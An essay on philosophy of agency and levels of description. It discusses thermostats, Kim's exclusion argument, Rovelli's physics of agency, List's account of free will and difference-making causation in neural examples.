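# Whether Any Level of Description Is Privileged for Deciding What Is an Agent

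## What a level of description is, and what it would be for one to be privileged

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system's state and how it changes. Physicists, biologists and psychologists choose different variables, so the same person can be described as a collection of particles or as someone who makes decisions. An agent is, roughly, something that acts and does not merely have things happen to it. Whether the person counts as an agent seems to depend on the description, since no list of particle positions contains a decision. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether any level is privileged, meaning that it has a better claim than the others to settle what is an agent.

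A thermostat is the usual simple example. An old-fashioned one contains a strip with brass on one side and steel on the other. The two metals shrink at different rates as the air cools, so the strip bends, touches a contact and lets a current flow to the boiler. An electrician might ignore the metals and describe a switch that is closed below 20 degrees and open otherwise. The householder will say that the device keeps the room at 20 degrees, or even that it thinks the room is too cold. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, similarly wrote of a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Nobody disputes the first two descriptions, but the householder's is contentious because a device that keeps a room at some temperature sounds like it has a goal.

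### The basic terms

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders 2004) defines a level as any finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, plus a statement of the feature of the system it stands for. For example, a traffic light can be described at a level with a single observable, colour, whose values are red, amber and green. At another level, the observable is wavelength, which can be any positive number. A rule connects the two levels by making the colour red exactly when the wavelength lies between two fixed limits, and similarly for amber and green.

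That rule is a coarse-graining, a map that groups many fine-grained states into one coarser state. The thermostat has one too, which maps every temperature below 20 to "cold" and every other temperature to "warm". List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, describes such a map as sorting possibilities into groups. A description at that level distinguishes between groups but not between members of the same group. One level is higher than another if its groups are strictly coarser. Many pairs of levels cannot be ordered this way. Floridi and Sanders, for example, contrast a wine buyer's variables (maker, vintage, price) with a taster's (acidity, colour, fruit), and neither set is a coarsening of the other. Picturing levels as a ladder, with physics at the bottom and agents near the top, is therefore a simplification.

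Coarse-graining discards information, which can change how a system appears to behave. Suppose that the exact temperatures of the room and the strip, together with the weather, determine what happens next. Someone who records only the position of the switch will find that "open" is sometimes followed by "open" and sometimes by "closed", and nothing in the record distinguishes the two cases. List argues more generally that a system is deterministic or indeterministic only at a given level of description. Agency could also be a property that a system has only under a particular description.

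A higher level usually supervenes on the lower one, however much it leaves out, which means that nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. The switch cannot go from open to closed while every atom in it stays where it was. List writes this as a function *s* from the set *W* of lower-level worlds to the set *W′* of higher-level worlds, with at least one lower-level world mapped to each higher-level world. If more than one is mapped to the same higher-level world, there is multiple realisation, meaning that different lower-level states can each constitute the same higher-level state. For example, either a bent metal strip or a transistor can close the circuit. Dennett gives the example of a spark plug, which can be replaced by various devices that fit the socket and leave the engine running as before. He thinks that anyone who misses this has not understood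 the engine.

Supervenience does not guarantee that a translation exists from the higher-level description into the lower-level one. List argues for this by counting. If there are infinitely many possible lower-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, but a language has only countably many sentences. Almost all of those sets therefore have no sentence that picks them out, and the set of physical worlds in which a given psychological claim is true may be one of them. The argument does not rule out a translation in any particular case. The thermostat has one, since "closed" just means that the metal touches the contact. Whether beliefs and intentions have one is an open question.

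The last basic term is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside without disturbing the other causes of its effects. Suppose you press the thermostat's contact shut with a finger while the room is warm, and the boiler lights. Pressing the contact didn't affect the gas or the mains supply, so the result is good evidence that the contact controls the boiler. If pressing it had also tripped the fuse, the boiler's failure to light would not have been evidence about the contact. Interventions on coarse variables are slightly ambiguous. "Make the room cold" could mean 19 degrees or minus 5. The switch responds the same way to both, but the water pipes could freeze at minus 5.

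### A minimal account of agency

Definitions of agency are plentiful, and many lean on words such as "goal" and "action" that need defining just as badly. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complained of this and tried to do better. Their account has become a common starting point. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate it in four parts. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings; it is the source of its own action; it has a goal or norm; and it regulates its behaviour adaptively, in the light of that goal. (Barandiaran and colleagues count three conditions and build the adaptive part into their full definition.)

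The conditions are easiest to understand through cases that fail them. A gas in a container has no boundary of its own, because the container supplies one. A cell undergoing passive osmosis has a boundary but does not drive the exchange. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease does originate in that person's body, but it serves no norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming serves a norm of the kitten's body, but the cat, not the kitten, produces it. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions, because it builds its own membrane and drives its own movement, and the movement keeps its metabolism going.

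Being the source of one's action is the hardest condition to pin down. Energy will not do as a test, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical influence will not do either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically for only a split second, and after that gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which the two interact:

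dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These equations treat system and environment alike. The asymmetry comes from a further one,

Δp = H_T(S),

where *p* is some part of *Q* and *T* is a stretch of time. For that stretch, the system's own state changes some of the conditions of the interaction, which the environment typically does not do. The diver's leg muscles replace one set of conditions (standing on rock) with another (free fall). Barandiaran and colleagues admit a weakness here that matters a good deal for the question of levels: what counts as a change in the conditions, and what as an ordinary interaction between variables, is often up to the modeller.

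On a loose reading of the four conditions, the thermostat might be an agent. It has a casing, sends a signal, and has a set temperature, and its output depends on its input. But Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own boundary and generate its own norms. They define an agent as a network of processes whose regulation helps keep some of those processes going. Each process depends on another, supports another, and would run down alone. The thermostat fails this standard because somebody else set it to 20, and its regulation does not preserve the strip, which would last just as well in a freezing room.

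They defend their strictness about boundaries with a regress argument. If a system is an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then the observer must already be an individual, which requires another observer to draw a line around the first, and so on without end. The regress shows that some individuals must set their own boundaries without an observer, but it does not obviously show that every agent must. The people who use a thermostat might still set its boundary. Abel and colleagues give observers a much larger role, arguing that each of the four conditions depends on a prior choice by whoever applies it.

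### Grain, boundary and vocabulary

Talk of "levels" conflates the choices of grain, boundary and vocabulary. Grain is how finely the chosen variables distinguish states. The boundary separates the parts of the candidate agent from its surroundings. Vocabulary is whether one describes the variables mechanically or in terms of beliefs, goals and choices. List's survey of what people mean by "levels" includes a rough counterpart for each: ways of sorting possibilities, hierarchies of parts and wholes, and languages.

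We can change any one of these in our description of the thermostat without changing the others. For example, we can change the grain by recording the temperature as cold or warm instead of to a tenth of a degree, while keeping the boundary at the casing and still using mechanical terms.

The boundary of a system can change while the list of variables (room temperature, strip, contact, boiler flame, dial setting) stays fixed and the description stays mechanical. If the boundary runs around the thermostat's casing, the heat comes from something in the environment. If it also includes the boiler, the system itself heats the room. If it includes the householder as well, the goal of 20 degrees now comes from inside the system. Moving the boundary alone therefore changes the verdict on two of the four conditions.

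Two descriptions of a thermostat can differ in vocabulary while being equally detailed, with both referring only to the casing and the two positions of the switch. The first explains that the contact closed because the temperature was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the second, that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 and wanted it to be at 65.

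The level of detail in a description can change whether something counts as an agent, just as the choice of boundary can. Under Floridi and Sanders's test, an agent responds to stimuli, can change state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Software that learns passes this test for a user who observes only how it interacts with its environment. They argue that if the user can also observe the program code, the software turns out to be following fixed rules and no longer counts as adaptable. The example is open to dispute, since a fixed rule for revising other rules still revises them, but a more detailed description can clearly remove the appearance that led someone to call something an agent.

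In systems more complicated than a thermostat, the three choices affect one another. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many inputs, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* calls it incredible that a physiological account would reveal anything common to just those behaviours. Calling them all "seeking food" changes the vocabulary, and it also changes the grain, because it sorts the behaviours into a new group. Boundary and vocabulary can be linked as well. Dennett points out that the thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments, so nothing inside the casing makes its state about warmth. Someone who draws the boundary at the casing can at most say that the device believes something or other is too low.

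An argument about one of these choices may therefore not settle the others. Someone could prove that two coarse variables predict the boiler perfectly and still have no reason to call either of them a belief. Floridi and Sanders make a related complaint about the popular three-tier schemes in cognitive science, including Dennett's three "stances". They say that people who use these schemes call a level of analysis the right one because it matches how the system is organised, but never explain why that way of dividing up the system is right.

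### Three senses of "privileged"

To call a level of description privileged is to say that it is a better basis than other levels for deciding what is an agent, but this claim can be much stronger or weaker.

In the strongest sense, a level is privileged if claims about agency are true only at that level. People with opposite views of agents can accept that there is such a level. A philosopher who thinks that only particles are real might say that claims are true only at the level of particle physics, and conclude that there are no agents. List says that choice and free will belong to the level of psychology and the human sciences, and that physics lacks the concepts needed even to state the question of what a person could have chosen. The particle view also requires a lowest level. List (2016), in *Levels*, asks whether there is one, and in the later paper he finds nothing incoherent in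 levels that descend forever.

In a more moderate sense, a level is privileged if it is best by a criterion that mentions no observer's interests. The criterion might be that a cause should be described in as much detail as its effect depends on, or that a description should be as short as the data allow. Claims at other levels can still be true, but they are worse by that criterion. Two people with different purposes who applied it correctly would get the same answer. However, observers' interests can still affect the answer unnoticed, because someone has to choose which effect to explain or which data to describe.

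In the weakest sense, a level is privileged if it is best for a stated purpose. A repairer needs to know about the strip and the contact, and a guest deciding whether to bring a jumper needs to know about the 20 degrees. Floridi and Sanders defend a position of this kind, which they call "pluralism without relativism". They hold that levels can be ranked by how well they use the available data and meet the demands of explanation and prediction, and that a level can be wrong for a given purpose.

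It is easy to slide from the weakest sense, "useful", to the strongest, "true". List argues explicitly for this step. Science works very well with many levels of description, he says, and it would be a sort of miracle if nothing in reality corresponded to them. The metaphysician John Heil, whom List cites as a critic, objects that we cannot infer the features of the world from our ways of describing it. Even if List is right, his argument supports every level that is indispensable to science and gives no reason to prefer one over the rest.

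Which sense is correct, if any, affects who is held to account, among other things. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), argue that software and organisations can be moral agents without free will or mental states, and they treat moral agency as separate from responsibility. They call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold set on the observables, and evil if some action crosses it. Whether something is an agent, and whether it is good or evil, are both relative to a level. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises this attempt to turn systems into moral agents, which might understandably worry people. If purposes alone rank levels, a company that describes its software as a set of fixed rules and a customer who says that the software turned her down may both be right, and a court would have to choose a level before it could ask who did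 what.

A second question is whether anyone can measure agency objectively. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looked for agents in simple model universes where the same laws hold everywhere, and found no accepted formal method even for picking out the entities that might be acting. Abel and colleagues conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to prior commitments. If they are right, two laboratories that get different answers about the same system may only have started from different commitments, and would need to compare those before comparing their results. If instead some criterion free of observers' interests selects a level, and both laboratories apply it to the same system but get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake.

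## The view that only microphysics is real and contains no agents

Someone who thinks only particles are real can conclude that there are no agents, because microphysics, the physics of the smallest parts of things, describes things only by quantities such as position, momentum and charge. The most influential argument used to support this view comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, although he was arguing for a different conclusion.

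### Kim's exclusion argument

A woman's intention to drink seems to cause her arm to reach for a cup, but so does a pattern of firing in her neurons. Kim asked what the intention could add to the neural cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct the version of his argument in his 2005 book premise by premise. The first six steps below simplify their reconstruction, and the last two extend it from intentions to agents. "Cause" means "sufficient cause" throughout.

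1. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a physical cause at that time.
2. Supervenience: whoever has an intention is in some physical state that suffices for having it.
3. Irreducibility: no mental property is identical with a physical property.
4. Exclusion: an event cannot have two sufficient causes at the same time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
5. An intention and the physical state on which it supervenes are not a genuine case of overdetermination.
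6. Therefore, intentions never cause bodily movements.
7. A system is an agent only if its intentions or goals cause some of what it does.
8. Therefore, nothing is an agent.

Overdetermination requires two independent causes, each of them enough alone, as when two stones hit a window at the same instant. The woman's intention and her neural state are not independent, because the neural state guarantees the intention. Her movement is therefore not overdetermined, and only one of the two can be its cause. If the neural state were not the cause, the movement would have no physical cause, which would violate closure. So the intention does not cause the movement.

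Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, borrows an example of a causally idle property. A singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The loudness and pitch break the glass, and the meaning of the words contributes nothing. If Kim's argument works and intentions are not physical states, the woman's intention likewise contributes nothing to her reaching.

Kim deliberately kept the closure premise weak enough to allow a physical event to have a non-physical cause as well as a physical one, because he thought a stronger version would rule out mental causation from the start. The evidence for closure is mostly the record of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a "no-gap argument" that physicists have found the causes of many kinds of physical event without ever needing a separate mental one. Some philosophers reject closure,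 citing chemistry or our experience of acting. A physicalist can fairly ask them for a case in which the particles in a brain moved differently than particle physics predicts.

Kim did not conclude that there are no agents. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* explains, he assumed that the mental has effects, derived a contradiction, and blamed irreducibility. If an intention just is a physical state, it causes whatever that state causes. Someone who wants to reach the conclusion that there are no agents must keep irreducibility and accept that intentions do nothing. To deny that intentions even exist takes a further principle, that whatever is real has causal powers. (The philosopher Paul Churchland arrives at a similar place by another route, arguing that talk of beliefs and desires is a false theory.)

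### The disappearing agent

A related worry is that a description that lists only events leaves out agency. In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked his readers to picture a world in which every event is either caused by other events or uncaused. Everything that anyone does then belongs to a course of events "that no one 'does' but that happens". Such a description includes the woman's reaching, as nerves firing and then muscles contracting, but her doing it seems to be missing.

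David Velleman (1992) found the same gap in the standard philosophical account of action, on which a desire and a belief together cause a bodily movement. He called it the problem of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He thought the standard account fits people who are in some way estranged from what they do, such as an addict who injects heroin while knowing it would be better to resist. Beliefs and desires move the addict too, so full-blooded action must involve something more. Velleman proposed looking for mental states that play the causal role we give to the agent, and identifying the agent with those states. This is also the physicalist's natural reply to Nagel, but Wallace, in *Agency*, remarks that common sense finds such reductions incredible.

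Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, traces the puzzle to the way Nagel and Velleman set it up. She holds that an action is somebody's doing something, so anyone who picks out an action has normally picked out an agent too. Someone who has picked out only events in nerves and muscles has not yet found an action. She imagines Jane, who hears a detailed account of electrochemical impulses that never mentions the organism they occur in, and is told that this is everything that happens when a person moves his arm at will. Jane could then explain how an arm comes to move, but not what it is for someone to move it. Hornsby concludes that to explain this, Jane needs a description that includes a person.

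Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, shows how much of this dispute depends on Kim's exclusion premise. When the cup is in the woman's hand, we can name the woman, her intention or her neurons as the cause. Someone who thinks only one of these answers can be right may argue from the neurons to the absence of an agent, as Himmelreich reads Nagel and Velleman. Hornsby and others use the same premise to argue in the other direction, from the fact that the woman got the cup to the conclusion that an account in terms of mental events alone must be wrong. Without the premise, Nagel's picture merely omits the agent. That omission would be evidence that there is no agent only if the picture were complete, which is the point in dispute.

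Helen Steward (2012) holds that agency is a real and irreducible power. Himmelreich reads her as identifying exercises of agency with causal powers at work in a process, and reports that by 2016 she gave the agent the special role of sustaining the process of action. On this account, the woman herself sustains her reach until she has the cup. A physicalist will ask whether her power ever makes a particle move differently from how it would move under the physical laws alone. If it does, closure is false and we should expect to find gaps in the physics of brains, but if it doesn't, the power seems to make no physical difference.

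One way out is to say that the woman's power includes nothing that her parts lack. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Both Gus and his foot hurt her, and nobody thinks that the two compete as causes. On this view, the agent is a cause and no physical law is broken, but her power is less independent than Steward wants. Steward insists that whether agents are causes is a separate question from whether they are reducible, and the example of Gus bears mainly on the first.

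### Agency as the neglect of physical links

Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that an agent is a system whose physical links we leave out of a given account. He draws this from the example of a compressed gas. Physicists say that if we compress a gas, its temperature rises. The gas heats up whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives air down a mountainside. The person or the wind counts as the agent only because we are describing the gas and have left out whatever moved them.

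Rovelli then distinguishes several kinds of agent by what we neglect and why. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent if we are studying the Moon's surface and do not care where the meteorite came from. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because its workings are complex but we could reconstruct them. A man who decides whether to open the door is an independent agent, because his workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Rovelli also allows for agents that behave randomly, and he sets aside supernatural ones that obey no physical law.

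To show that choosing needs nothing beyond ordinary physics, he builds a very simple chooser. A hot body at temperature T_a sits in a cooler world at temperature T_w, which has *N* parts with equal average energy. From time to time the body interacts with one part at random and passes it some heat *Q*, so that for a while this part is warmer than the rest. Anyone who tracks only the energies of the *N* parts will see a single past followed by one of *N* possible futures. Learning which future came about supplies log₂ *N* bits of information. The transfer also raises the entropy by about

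ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a,

and Rovelli argues that the information cannot exceed this increase, because it has to come from somewhere. If the two temperatures are equal, the increase is zero and there can be no choice. Even a choice between two options requires

C(T_a − T_w) ≫ kT_w,

where *C* is the body's heat capacity and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. In other words, the chooser's spare heat must be large compared with the random thermal energy of its surroundings.

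The model is consistent with deterministic laws, because the coarse description leaves out the details that determine which part gets the heat. But it captures little of what agency involves. The hot body has no goal and regulates nothing, so it fails two of the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set. Rovelli has shown how several futures can be open at a coarse level, but the hot body does not warm its neighbour for a reason.

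Rovelli says that agency makes no sense at the microscopic level, except as a metaphor. Someone who denies that there are agents could cite this, but Rovelli also says that our sense of an open future is accurate about the macroscopic world. On his account, the direction of time depends on coarse-graining, as agency does, because we cannot state that entropy was low in the past without grouping microscopic states into macroscopic ones. So if absence from microphysics makes agency unreal, it makes entropy and the direction of time unreal too. A reductionist could accept that, but the objection would then not be specific to agents.

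### Humans and machines

All these arguments apply to machines and people alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exclusion threatens any property that different physical systems can realise, mental or not. A program that controls a door can run on many kinds of hardware. If the electric charges in its circuits exclude the program as the cause of the door's opening, then a human doorman's neurons exclude his decision in the same way.

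So the argument that a machine cannot be an agent because it is only electrons moving through circuits would also rule out people, who are only particles too. Denying agency to machines alone requires a difference at some higher level, such as whether they generate their own norms, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of agents. Rovelli's distinction between the computer and the man will not separate machines from people for long, because it depends on what we can reconstruct. A program too complex for anyone to reconstruct would count as an independent agent by his definition, just as the man does.

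### From parts to wholes

Even if no microphysical variable is an agent, something composed of such variables may be one. A gas has a pressure, although no single molecule does. The physicalist can reply that we can calculate a gas's pressure from the motion of its molecules, but nobody can do the same for agency. That is a reasonable demand for an explanation, but failing to meet it would show only that we don't understand how particles make up an agent, not that they don't make one up.

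Kim's argument has a similar gap, because irreducibility is about properties while exclusion is about particular events. The woman's forming an intention and her neurons' firing may be one event with two properties, in which case there is only one cause and nothing for it to exclude. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri say that Kim relies on an unstated assumption about when events are identical, and that this assumption could by itself imply that his opponents are wrong. Physicalists can reply that even if there is a single event, we can ask whether it moved the arm because it was an intention or because it was a firing of neurons, just as we can ask whether the singer's shriek broke the glass by its pitch or by its meaning. The exclusion problem then arises again for the two properties.

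### Choices at a coarser level

Determinism also challenges agency. If the laws and the present physical state allow only one future, the woman apparently never had a choice. List (2014) replies in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* that a system can be deterministic at one level and not at another. He places choices and options at the agential level, where we describe people as agents.

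Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), an article about List's book *Why Free Will Is Real*, summarizes his view as "You make choices even if your atoms don't." Suppose a woman is sitting in a café and has not yet ordered, and that two physical states, *p* and *q*, both fit this description. The physical laws lead from *p* to her ordering tea and from *q* to her ordering coffee. Each physical state has exactly one future, but the agential state of sitting there without having ordered has two, so List calls both actions "agentially possible".

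A thermostat has two possible futures when someone records only the position of its switch, but nobody thinks this gives the switch a choice. List therefore needs a reason to take the woman's options more seriously, and he appeals to science. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* offers an "indispensability argument", and the 2014 paper appeals to our best theories of human behaviour, which in his view support the agential perspective. An electrician can remove the uncertainty about the switch by reading a thermometer, but psychologists have no such instrument for the woman in the café. The physicalist will say that this is only a limit on psychologists, and that a being able to calculate the path of every particle, like the Martians Dennett imagines, would know what she was going to order.

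Other critics deny that List can keep the levels separate. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, built a probabilistic model that contains both levels and most of List's commitments. Adding determinism at the physical level implied that the agent could not do otherwise at the agential level either. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to show that physical information is relevant to what an agent can do. In the café, the woman is in fact in either *p* or *q*, and if she is in *p*, she will not order coffee.

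This objection is correct about what will happen, but it may not settle what is possible for her. Even if the state of a chess player's brain will lead him to move his knight, he could legally move a bishop instead. To call a move possible under the rules is to ignore the state of his brain, and to call an action possible for an agent may likewise be to ignore the exact state of the particles. The dispute is then about which kind of possibility matters for choice, which can't be settled by physics alone.

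Even if List is right, Kim's argument is unaffected, because an agent could have several options while her intention did nothing to select one. List and Menzies answer Kim separately in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, arguing that an intention can make a difference to an action when its exact neural realisation does not.

### Whether causal powers drain away

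If neurons exclude intentions as causes, it is hard to see why molecules don't exclude neurons. Block points out that there is plausibly no mental difference without a neurological one, no neurological difference without a biochemical one, and so on down through atomic physics to elementary particles. Under the exclusion premise, each level loses its causal power to the level below. If there is no lowest level, arguably nothing causes anything. If there is one, all causation happens there, and it is as wrong to say that neurons move the arm as to say that the intention does.

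Block thinks physics has not settled whether there is a lowest level, and Kim did not dispute that there might be none. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that because physicists have not established that matter has a lowest level, they have not established that cancer ever causes death, so his client owes no damages. Everyone should reject this defence, and Block blames the exclusion premise for it.

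One of Kim's replies to this kind of worry was that a person's mental, neural and atomic properties all belong to the same person, so no causal power passes from her to smaller things. Block grants this but thinks it achieves little, since her mental properties still lose their power to her physical ones. Kim's better reply is that some properties of a whole are identical with an arrangement of its parts. If being water is the same property as being made of H₂O, the two don't compete for causal power. The same would hold for a physiological property and the biochemical arrangement that constitutes it, so causal power would not drain below the physiological level.

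Block doubts that there are enough identities of this kind, because one property can have several compositions. Diamond is crystalline and glass is not, yet both are rigid, and the same law of conservation of angular momentum covers both while they stay rigid. Kim's usual response is to split the property. He argued that if Martians had brains wired quite differently from ours, we should not expect laws about human pain to hold for them, and that "pain" might name several properties, each with its own physical basis. By the same reasoning there would be two kinds of rigidity, even though the same law covers both. Agency would presumably split as well, into human agency, octopus agency and so on. There would still be agents, but no single property would make them all agents.

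The appeal to identity helps Kim more than it helps someone who denies that there are agents. If identity can preserve the causal power of water and neurons, it might preserve that of intentions too. The denier would need a reason to accept identities all the way up to physiology but reject the next one. Multiple realisation cannot be that reason, since rigid bodies are multiply realised as well. The denier could instead say that only particles cause anything and that "cancer causes death" is a convenient fiction. That position is consistent, provided that there is a lowest level, but it gives up every causal claim in medicine along with agency.

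### Whether physics contains causes

Kim's argument assumes that there are physical causes, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell denied in 1913. In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, he observed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy, and he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age".

Russell's main target was the principle "same cause, same effect". The principle is useful only if causes recur, so we must describe them loosely. "A penny goes into the slot of a ticket machine" can happen many times, but a penny at an exact temperature, dropped with an exact force, might do so only once. Some time must also pass between cause and effect, and in that time an earthquake could wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we have to include the surroundings in the cause,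 but once we include all of them, the cause is so detailed that it will almost certainly never recur. He also thought that people imagine causes "operating" because they model them on acts of will. That would be a problem for anyone who uses physical causes to argue that the will does nothing.

If Russell is right that microphysics contains no causes, but intentions do cause movements, then closure is false, because the movements have causes and none of them is microphysical. If nothing causes anything, closure is trivially true, but particles have no more causal power than intentions do. Russell's own position was close to the second, so it offers little support to defenders of agents. He did allow that when one event has dependably followed another, as breaking glass follows a thrown stone, we may call the earlier one the cause. He added that all such regularities depend on a certain vagueness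 in how we define the events. An intention to reach for a cup is vague in this way, unlike an exact arrangement of particles.

The physicalist can repair the premise. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out a causal argument for physicalism whose first premise is that every physical event has physical causes that either suffice for it or fix its chances. We can also drop the word "cause", so that nothing Russell says counts against the premise. It then becomes the claim that the complete physical state at one time, together with the laws, fixes what the arm will do or how likely each movement is.

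But the exclusion premise is much less plausible when it is about fixing. If the state of everything in the room a moment ago fixed the movement of the woman's arm, then so did the state of everything in the building at that moment, and neither excludes the other. If the laws work equally well in both directions of time, as Rovelli takes the elementary laws to do, a later state also fixes an earlier one, but nobody would say that the later state brought the earlier one about. To argue that the particles exclude the intention as a cause, the physicalist needs a notion of causing that is stronger than fixing, and must show that exact arrangements of particles satisfy it and intentions do not.

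## The view that intentions, not neurons, make the difference to action

On one account of causation, a cause must make a difference to its effect, which is a stronger requirement than fixing that the effect occurs. The exact state of a woman's neurons may fix that she reaches for her cup, but she would probably have reached for it even if one neuron had fired a thousandth of a second later. If she had not intended to reach, her hand would have stayed on the table. List and Menzies argue that in cases like this the intention causes the movement and the exact neural state does not. This reverses Kim's exclusion argument, in which the neural state excludes the intention as a cause.

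### A pigeon that pecks at red

The idea goes back to a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a crimson target, and she pecks. The target's crimson color was sufficient to make her peck, because everything crimson is red. But saying that she pecked because it was crimson wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a scarlet one. Red is "proportional" to the pecking, meaning that it includes all the detail the effect depends on and no more.

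Yablo makes this more exact in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off crimson, because Sophie would also have pecked at a target that was red but not crimson. Yablo treats pain the same way. If a man's headache makes him wince, and he would still have winced had the headache had a different neural basis, then the headache screens off his actual brain state and is the better candidate for the cause.

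### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies turn proportionality into a definition. A property *F* makes a difference to a property *G* if and only if both of these are true:

1. If *F* were present, *G* would be present.
2. If *F* were absent, *G* would be absent.

They interpret each condition as a claim about the closest possible situations, meaning those most similar to the actual one in the respects that matter. The first condition holds if *G* is present in all the closest situations that have *F*, and the second if *G* is absent from all the closest situations that lack *F*. For Sophie, these might be situations in which she has had the same training and sees targets in the same apparatus. Red meets both conditions, but crimson fails the second if a scarlet target appears in some of the closest situations without a crimson one.

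Their medical example shows how the conditions determine how much detail the description of a cause should have. Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and that 150 mg or more cures an illness while less does not. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" is too vague to be the cause, because 100 mg would not have cured her. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have cured her. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

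### Monkeys reaching for targets

List and Menzies take their neural example from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech. In *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, Musallam, Corneil and colleagues were working towards devices that would let paralysed people control equipment by intending to reach for something. They recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for a particular target, such as a piece of fruit. They then wrote a program that used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

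The program used average firing rates, in spikes per second, and very different sequences of spikes can have the same average. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for some target, and this time the intention consists in an exact firing pattern, *N₁₁*. List and Menzies say that if *N₁₁* had been absent, another pattern would have realised the same intention and the monkey would still have reached for the target. So *N₁₁* fails the second condition. The intention meets both conditions, because without it the monkey would not have reached for that target.

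This argument goes some way beyond the data. The researchers inferred the monkeys' intentions from their movements, and a success rate of 67.5% falls far short of a rule that holds in every relevantly similar situation. Recordings also cannot show directly what a monkey would have done if one exact pattern had replaced another with the same average.

Another difficulty is that an average firing rate is still a fact about neurons. If each intention goes with its own pattern of average rates, as List and Menzies suppose, then the averages meet the two conditions whenever the intention does. The example then supports using a coarser-grained description, but it gives no reason to prefer talk of intentions to talk of neurons.

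Yablo's paper takes a possible answer from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to be up there. Quine thought the physiological states that count as wanting this are too varied for any manageable anatomical description to cover. If he was right, no neural variable has the appropriate grain for the cat, and we need the word "wants" to pick out what made the difference. But neuroscientists can predict a monkey's reach from average firing rates, so they have found at least a rough neural variable for the monkey. The answer may therefore work for some desires and not for others.

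### When causes at two levels exclude each other

If causes are difference-makers, Sophie is a counterexample to Kim's exclusion principle, since crimson was sufficient for her peck but red caused it. List and Menzies then consider a fairer version of the principle, on which a higher-level property and the lower-level property that realises it never both make a difference to the same effect. Let *M* be an intention, *N* the exact neural state that realises it on this occasion, and *B* some behaviour. They prove that *M* and *N* both make a difference to *B* exactly when

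1. *B* is present in all the closest situations with *M*;
2. *B* is absent from all the closest situations without *M*; and
3. *B* is absent from all the closest situations without *N* that still have *M*.

The first two conditions together mean that *M* makes a difference to *B*. If they hold, *B* would be present if *N* were present, because *N* brings *M* with it. We still have to check that *B* would be absent if *N* were absent. The closest situations without *N* may include some that also lack *M*, and the second condition guarantees that *B* is absent from those. In the others, a different neural state realises the same intention, and the third condition applies to them. So once we know that the intention makes a difference, the only open question is what would have happened if it had had a slightly different neural basis.

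If the behaviour would still have occurred in at least some of these situations, List and Menzies call the causal relation between intention and behaviour realisation-insensitive. The exact neural state then makes no difference, and the intention excludes it as a cause, which they call "downwards exclusion". If the behaviour would have disappeared in all of them, the relation is realisation-sensitive, and the intention and the neural state are both causes.

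An intention can exclude its neural basis as a cause of one effect but not of another. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake imagines someone whose intention to dial a phone number makes a difference to both the dialling and a shaking of the hand. If the intention had had a slightly different neural basis, the person would still have dialled, but their hand would have been steady. The intention therefore excludes the neural state as a cause of the dialling, but both cause the shaking.

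The neural state can also exclude the intention as a cause. List and Menzies imagine a monkey that performs a specific action if and only if it is in the exact neural state *N₁₁*. Other neural states could realise the same intention without leading to that action, so the intention fails the first condition and only the neural state is a cause. The same happens with a pigeon that pecks only at crimson things, because showing it something red would not be enough to make it peck.

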